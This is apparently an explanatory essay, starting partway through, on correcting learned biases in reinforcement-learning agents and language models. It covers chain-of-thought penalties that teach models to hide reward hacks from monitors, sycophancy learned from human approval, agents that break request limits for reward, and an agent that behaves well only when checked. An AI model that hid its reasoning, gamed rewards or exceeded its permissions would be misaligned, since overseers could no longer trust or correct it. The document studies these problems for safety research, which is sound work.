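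Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. A model that mentioned every hack might therefore learn to work honestly, at least at first. In Google's run, the model failed to mention about one hack in nine at the start, so training had plenty of unmentioned hacks to reinforce.

Both effects had appeared in an earlier experiment. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalizing suspicious reasoning prevented some cheating, but a monitor that read the reasoning missed almost all the remaining cheating. The researchers had hidden the model's actions from this monitor to isolate the effect.

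In the same work, one correction dealt with the cause of the hacking. During training, an agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its practice tasks. The team fixed the bugs that made these hacks possible, which removed the reward for them, and the rate of hacking fell sharply. The agent's reasoning remained useful for finding other hacks because nobody had penalized its content.

Concealment makes later corrections harder, because a teacher who can no longer find a habit in the model's written reasoning has to look for it in thousands of lines of code. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to apply strong training pressure to written reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present Google's accident as an example of why Google does not penalize such reasoning either.

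Anthropic, like Google, has had such accidents, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several of them. The risk may also depend on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

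Avoiding the penalty does not guarantee complete reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examines how faithfully written reasoning reflects what a model does, and the silent hacks at the start of Google's run are another reason for caution. A teacher can use the reasoning to find a bias, but if the bias doesn't appear there, that is weak evidence that a correction has worked.

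### When approval teaches the habit

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes the answer less accurate. It is especially hard to correct with human feedback because models can learn it from human approval.

This can happen in two ways. In the first, the reward model uses agreement as a shortcut for judging quality. Users are often right, so good answers often agree with them. Ye and colleagues describe a reward model trained on comparisons in which the better answer usually agrees with the user. It learns to score agreement highly, then ranks answers wrongly when the better one disagrees. This can occur even if the people who made the comparisons made no mistakes.

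In the second, the people judging the answers prefer agreement or cannot tell that a convincing answer is wrong. In the experiment cited in the 2026 safety report, for example, feedback made systems more persuasive but not more accurate, in effect hiding errors from the people who were supposed to correct them. Research from 2026, cited by Shen (2026) in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, suggests why people miss such errors. It associated overreliance on chatbots with superficial checking and with accepting misinformation despite hesitation.

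Even a mild preference for agreement can produce a strong habit. Suppose people choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer then has a reward that is higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The policy that maximizes the training objective is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp[r(x, y) / β]

If the model initially agreed half the time, the table shows how often it would agree after training.

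| β | Factor by which the odds of agreeing increase | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

With a β of 1, the model agrees as often as people prefer it to. With a β of 0.1, it almost always agrees, even though four in ten people preferred the other answer. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but the calculation shows how optimization can turn a slight tendency in the feedback into a dominant one in the model.

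The two causes need different corrections. If agreement is only a shortcut, the designer can add comparisons in which the user is wrong and the better answer contradicts the user. These comparisons separate the cue from the goal, as LazyEnemy does in Pong. If the evaluators favour agreement, they may choose the wrong answer in these comparisons too, so the designer needs evaluators who know the correct answer or can check it.

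Asking evaluators to mark down flattery could cause the same problem that arises with written reasoning. They would penalize the flattery they noticed but still approve of subtler agreement. If a designer then asked the same people to measure sycophancy, it might appear to have decreased when it had only become harder to recognize.

### Correcting several shortcuts in a reward model

Besides agreement, a reward model can rely on an answer's length or tone. Ye and colleagues mention a less obvious shortcut, in which models associate a topic such as food with positive sentiment, whatever the text says about it. Correcting one shortcut can increase reliance on another, as it did in the experiments with car pictures, so there is good reason to correct them together.

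Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM (Preference-based Reward Invariance for Shortcut Mitigation), is designed for this. They treat changes such as lengthening an answer or making its tone friendlier as operations that should leave its reward the same. For each shortcut j, the designer supplies a measure Φⱼ, which can be as simple as a word count or can come from a language model that judges the answer's tone. PRISM then calculates how similar the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l are on these measures:

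K = Σⱼ αⱼ exp[−‖Φⱼ(y_w) − Φⱼ(y_l)‖² / ωⱼ²]

The weights αⱼ add up to 1, and ωⱼ sets how large a difference has to be before it counts. K is 1 if the two answers match on every shortcut and close to 0 if they differ greatly on all of them. The reward model learns by minimizing

L = −mean[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − λ₁K)] + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²

where σ is the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability under the Bradley–Terry model, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two changes that PRISM makes to ordinary training.

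The first change gives pairs that match on the shortcuts more weight in training. Suppose length is the only shortcut, λ₁ is 1, and the preferred answer's reward is currently 1 higher than the rejected answer's. If the answers have very different lengths, the push to widen this gap in reward has a strength of 1 − σ(1), or about 0.27. If they have the same length, the strength is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. Length cannot explain why people preferred one of two equally long answers, so these pairs push the model to learn something other than length.

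The second change penalizes any correlation between the reward and a shortcut, such as length, across a batch of answers. A reward model that gives high scores to long answers would have a larger loss.

In experiments, reward models trained with PRISM ranked answers more accurately than earlier reward models on comparisons unlike those in training. Language models trained with the corrected rewards also relied less on the shortcuts. The second result is better evidence than the first because the aim is to correct what the language model does. The experiments showed that PRISM reduced the targeted biases but did not establish that it eliminated them.

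PRISM measures only shortcuts that someone has named, so reliance could still shift to others. It could also overcorrect when a cue is legitimately related to quality. For example, suppose users ask yes-or-no questions and are right about the answer 80% of the time, while a model answers correctly half the time, whether or not the user is right. A perfect reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one then has a correlation of 0.6 with agreement, because correct answers usually agree with the user.

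PRISM would penalize this reward even though it depends only on correctness. To reduce the penalty, the reward model could learn to score correct answers that agree with the user too low, or wrong answers that disagree too high. A language model trained on this reward model might become contrarian. The designer could prevent this by including equal numbers of prompts where the user is right and where the user is wrong, because a perfect reward would then be uncorrelated with agreement.

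### Before or after the habit forms

OpenAI's models had already learned to mention goblins when the company discovered the habit. If designers know beforehand what could go wrong, they can include the correction from the start of training. Shen tested the same penalty in both situations.

The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that used software tools to complete simulated work. In one kind of task, it processed jobs with its own computing capacity and with requests to an outside service. The instructions limited the number of requests, but the tools allowed more. Every request did real work, so the reward measured useful output correctly and left out only whether the agent had permission to make the request.

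Shen kept tasks that met two conditions. The agent had to be able to reach the goal within the rules, and breaking them had to earn more than any permitted strategy could. If V_c is the best reward within the rules and V_s is the best reward outside them, then V_s > V_c. The correction subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward if the agent breaks a rule at any point during the task. In theory, a permitted strategy becomes the best one if

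λ > V_s − V_c

For example, if the best violation earns 0.9 and the best permitted strategy earns 0.7, any penalty above 0.2 makes the permitted strategy the better choice. Shen used a penalty of 1. The table shows the results for the tasks with outside requests. Each condition had 48 attempts.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on task reward only | Trained with the penalty from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
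| Attempts with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work done with a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A violation counts as profitable here only if the attempt earned more than the best permitted strategy could. The agent trained on the task reward did more work under the limit, but largely by making forbidden requests.

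When Shen raised the limit, the agent used the extra requests, so the penalty had not simply taught it to avoid the outside service, the way the simulated moon lander learned to stay away from the ground. In one pair of tasks, the agent went from 9 requests to 17 and its work score rose from 0.708 to 1.000. It broke no rules in either task.

In this experiment, the penalty prevented the profitable habit from forming, although the agent still broke the rules in 4 of 48 attempts. With so few attempts, the experiment could have missed a profitable violation rate of a few per cent.

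Correction was less successful after the habit had formed. Shen continued training an agent that had already learned to break the rules, either with the penalty or on the task reward alone. The penalty reduced but did not eliminate profitable violations in both kinds of resource task, and it did not greatly reduce useful work. Shen compared each penalized agent with one trained without the penalty and did not directly compare early and late penalties, so the experiments do not measure exactly how much the delay weakened the correction.

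The learning algorithm may be part of the reason. Shen used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which lets the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out of the advantages. One of Shen's runs used groups of eight attempts. If attempts are independent, all eight would break a rule in almost no groups at the initial violation rate of 27.1%, in about 10% of groups at 75%, and in about 84% at 97.9%. The penalty would therefore affect training least when the habit was strongest. Shen did not test this explanation, but a teacher could check it by adding recorded examples of permitted solutions to the groups.

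After a long training run in which only a quarter of the tasks rewarded breaking the rules, 97.9% of attempts contained profitable violations. Earlier in training, the rate with this mixture of tasks was 18.8%, compared with 81.3% when all the tasks rewarded violations. Reducing the number of bad incentives delayed the habit but did not prevent it, so an early test could have made the mixture look much safer than it was.

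The penalty's effect partly carried over to other rules. Shen tested the agents on 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed while the agent was working. The agent trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on the task reward alone, and both did all the required work. Shen trained another pair of agents only on software repairs, then tested them on a resource allocation task. Profitable violations were still frequent with the penalty, at 27.4%, compared with 45.2% without it. These results suggest that the penalty did not just move the violations to related rules. Shen did not test whether the same holds for larger models.

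Giving the penalty from the start requires knowing the rule in advance. Shen could do this because the experiment began with a list of rules to break. Nobody at OpenAI had a reason to write a rule about goblins before the goblins appeared.

The penalty also needs to depend on what the agent does. Shen's program recorded every request, and the agent could not change the record, so leaving a violation out of its written reasoning would not have helped it avoid the penalty. Ordinary workplaces seldom have such complete records. If a check detects a violation with probability p, the average penalty is pλ. In the example where breaking the rules earns an extra 0.2, a penalty of 1 that applies to one violation in ten reduces the reward by 0.1 on average, so the agent would still gain by breaking the rules.

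## Testing whether the bias is gone

A corrected agent often scores better than the original, but a higher score does not show that the bias is gone. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 10% of its trips because it is clumsy and on another 2% because it follows a misleading cue. If retraining halves the failures from clumsiness and leaves the reliance on the cue unchanged, the success rate still rises from 88% to 93%.

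When biased behaviour earns a high score, the teacher needs a separate measure of success. In Kangaroo, uncorrected agents scored fairly high without finishing the level, so Delfosse and colleagues also counted completed levels.

The reward that a teacher has just repaired is an especially poor measure of whether the bias is gone. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models learned in successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed.

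Checking the learned reward against the true one is not enough either. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) found that a learned reward for a simulated four-legged robot correlated strongly with the true reward but still produced poor agents. With a simulated humanoid, the correlation was lower, but the agents performed almost as well as an expert.

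The teacher therefore has to test what the agent does. A reasonable test has four steps:

1. Run the agent in pairs of situations that differ only in the suspect cue.
2. Try situations that the correction never covered.
3. Check the skills that should not have changed.
4. Repeat the test with the teacher absent.

### Pairs that differ only in the cue

In a paired test, the agent starts twice from the same situation, once with the usual cue and once with a misleading one. The versions of Pong with a hidden or idle opponent work on this principle. The table shows made-up results for 200 pairs.

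| | Succeeds with misleading cue | Fails with misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with usual cue** | 170 | 18 |
| **Fails with usual cue** | 2 | 10 |

The success rate falls from 94% to 86% when the cue misleads. The 180 pairs with matching results don't show the direction of the cue's effect. If the cue made no difference, the other 20 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 18 to 2 would occur by chance only about 0.04% of the time.

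The agent might also fail because the altered scene looks strange. To check this, the teacher can add a third version with an equally conspicuous change to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the score display. If performance falls just as much, the suspect cue may not be the problem.

Success and failure are coarse measures, so it also helps to compare the policy's action probabilities in the paired states. A cue can shift these probabilities considerably without changing the most likely action. Alavi's test with eight artificial shortcuts showed that a teacher who looks only for changed decisions can miss a lot.

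### New situations, old skills and no teacher

An agent can learn the corrected cases without giving up the shortcut. Suppose a teacher retrains a Pong agent with the opponent hidden in some games. The agent could learn to follow the ball when the opponent is hidden and the opponent's paddle when it is visible. It would pass any test with a hidden opponent but fail when the opponent is visible and idle. The teacher should reserve for testing at least one way of altering the cue. The teacher should also vary other cues in these tests, since the agent may now rely on one of them.

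To check for lost skills, the teacher can run the old and new agents in the same ordinary situations. Some should be situations where the cue is legitimately useful. A corrected Pong agent should still aim past an opponent it can see, and a language model corrected for sycophancy should still agree with users who are right.

Small losses in skill take many episodes to detect. If a correction lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 85%, a standard comparison needs nearly 700 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Finding no significant difference in 20 episodes is therefore weak evidence that the agent kept its skills.

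To repeat the test without the teacher, evaluators remove takeovers, corrective instructions and, as far as possible, any sign that someone is checking. Takeovers can hide failures, and an instruction can suppress a habit that remains in the network, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. In Langlois and Everitt's simulation game, one agent behaved well when the overseer checked it and exploited the reward afterwards.

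If the agent will keep learning after the teacher leaves, the test should include a period of learning without the teacher. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, so an agent's success while an annotator is still comparing new clips depends partly on those comparisons.

### How many trials to run

If a bias shows in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance that n trials all miss it is

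P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing the bias at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| How often the bias shows | Chance that 100 trials miss it | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 episodes | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1 in 50 | 13% | 149 |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |

A hundred clean trials are therefore more likely than not even if the bias still shows in 1 of 200 episodes.

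By the same formula, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n for large n. Many robot studies use 10 to 30 attempts per task. The limit is 26% after 10 successes in 10 attempts and 9.5% after 30 in 30, which Kwon and colleagues' robot achieved following a one-sentence correction.

Paired situations can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the bias shows in 1 of 200 ordinary episodes because the cue misleads in 1% of them and the agent then fails half the time. If every trial has a misleading cue, five trials have a 97% chance of revealing the bias. The teacher still needs to know how often the cue misleads in ordinary use to estimate how much harm the bias would do.

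These numbers can be too optimistic. Six hundred episodes on the same ten levels provide less information than 600 on different levels. If the person judging the episodes notices the bias only half the time, the number of episodes needed to detect a 1-in-200 bias doubles to about 1,200.

Testing a correction method, rather than a single corrected agent, also requires several training runs. If a method leaves the bias in place in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all show no bias. Many of the experiments on correction used only three runs.

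### Simulated teachers who take over

Even a large test shows only that a correction worked with the teacher who gave it. In many experiments that teacher was a program, which costs less than a human teacher and gives repeatable feedback but may intervene in ways that people do not. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether simulated teachers lead to the same conclusions as human ones.

They started from their test of Q-OIL and five alternatives with real people, and ranked the six algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated teachers. One took over at random, about as often as people did. Another reacted to single bad actions, much like the teachers in the RLIF experiments. The third reacted to a lack of progress, with

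P(takeover) = α if V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

where V is a strong policy's value estimate, k is the number of steps the teacher looks back, and δ is the threshold for progress. All three used the same kind of imperfect corrections, which came from a policy that succeeded 50% to 70% of the time.

| Simulated teacher | Predicted takeovers that matched a person's | People's takeovers that it predicted | Ranking of the algorithms |
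|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% | Same as with people (rank correlation 1.0) |
| Reacts to single bad actions | 11.4% | 44.9% | Less similar, and more favourable to HG-DAgger |
| Takes over at random | 8.4% | 8.4% | Less similar, and more favourable to HIL-SERL |

The choice of simulated teacher can therefore determine which algorithm appears better. RLIF, for example, beat HG-DAgger in most of the RLIF paper's simulations but did worse than HG-DAgger when people were the teachers.

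The perfect correlation is encouraging, but it comes from only six algorithms. A random ordering of six would match the human ranking exactly once in 720 times, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But Q-OIL, Q-OIL without imitation, and the same training without the bonus are closely related. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn with people, so their relative order may mean little. Swapping two neighbouring algorithms would lower the correlation from 1.0 to 0.94.

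The best model also had an advantage because Teegavarapu and colleagues tuned it on human data. They chose the values of k and δ that best predicted people's takeovers, using one setting for all participants and tasks, and did not tune the model on the rankings. The chosen threshold was −0.158 over nine steps, so the model predicts a takeover when the robot's situation has become clearly worse, not simply when progress has stopped. More than four-fifths of the takeovers it predicted came at moments when the person had not stepped in. The model may be good enough for ranking these algorithms without realistically imitating a person.

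### Simulated preferences

Researchers have studied simulated teachers more extensively for comparisons between recordings. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark in which the simulated teacher can make several kinds of error. The teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that each clip's total reward becomes

β Σₜ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r(t)

Here r(t) is the true reward at step t of a clip of length H, and β sets how consistently the teacher prefers the better clip. A γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by giving later steps more weight. With the benchmark's value of 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip has 0.6% of the weight of the last. Other versions of the teacher reverse 10% of their answers, skip a question when both clips are bad, or declare a tie when the clips are about equally good.

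Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers. Skipped questions and ties did much less harm, and on the four-legged walking task they led to better results than perfect answers. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most of the environments, so the errors affected the algorithms' performance more than their ranking. However, comparing only two algorithms gave little opportunity to detect a change in ranking.

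*RIME* (2024) later tested a method designed for noisy preferences on four of these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) used the benchmark's error scheme to alter 16% or 28% of its simulated answers. It also simulated several users who wanted different things, which is useful because a method that averages their answers may satisfy none of them.

Random errors are probably easier to correct than systematic ones, since they tend to cancel out over many answers. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the simulated annotator with contractors who had no experience in reinforcement learning, and their comparison suggests that people's errors are often systematic. In most of the nine Atari games, agents learned about equally well from the contractors and the simulated annotator. They learned better from the contractors in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's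 Revenge and Pong.

The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was exploring in a promising direction. This preference taught some agents to repeat fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalized the character's death, which the game score does not. A program that reverses a random 10% of its answers would reproduce neither problem. The study had fewer runs with people than with the program, so the results for individual games are uncertain.

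Feedback from groups of people creates a further difficulty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used perfect simulated answers in its main experiments and crowd-sourced human answers in another. It suggests that the crowd's answers may have mixed several distinct preferences, which algorithms designed for a single teacher may not capture. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made another simplification when they tested reward repair with a simulated teacher that never declares a tie, since real users might declare one.

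Researchers can also try to make people behave more like the preference model. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned to judge clips in a particular way, then compared 50 pairs. Training them to consider how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible led to near-optimal learned rewards more often than giving them no such training. Training them to add up the rewards in each clip worked comparatively poorly. A teacher's instructions are therefore part of the correction method, and a test with a simulated teacher leaves these instructions out.

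### Comparing kinds of feedback at equal cost

In the most extensive comparison of feedback types, Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds in ten environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives one score to a whole group of similar states and actions. The study does not measure how much each kind of feedback achieves per hour of a person's time, which a designer needs to know when choosing between demonstrations, praise and comparisons.

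Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Descriptions were less sensitive to added errors than ratings and comparisons. But the program calculated each description from the true rewards of the group, which a person could not do. There were about 10,000 items of each kind of feedback, although some kinds take more effort to give. A person can compare two clips with one click, while 10,000 demonstrations of 50 steps each would require half a million steps of skilled control.

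The same kind of feedback can also take very different amounts of effort, depending on the person and the equipment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the evaluator's skill, while comparisons don't show precisely how strong a preference is. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared three ways of demonstrating the same tasks and found that guiding the robot's arm by hand was generally easier and more efficient than using a joystick or hand gestures.

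Ibarz and colleagues came closer to measuring human effort. They report that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance in Atari games, an estimate based mostly on simulated comparisons. The demonstrations took little time to produce. Those for Beamrider contained 38,665 steps, or about 43 minutes of play, while 3,400 comparisons at ten seconds each would take more than nine hours. But the demonstrations came from an expert game tester, and in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, they made the agents worse.

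Li, Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between an extra hour of corrections and an extra hour of demonstrations. But like the other studies, theirs measured success at the task, not how much of a known bias remained. To compare how well different kinds of feedback remove a bias, researchers could assign each kind to a different group of people and give every group copies of the same biased agent and the same amount of time, including time to learn the controls. Each person should correct only one copy, because someone who has corrected the bias before knows what to look for.
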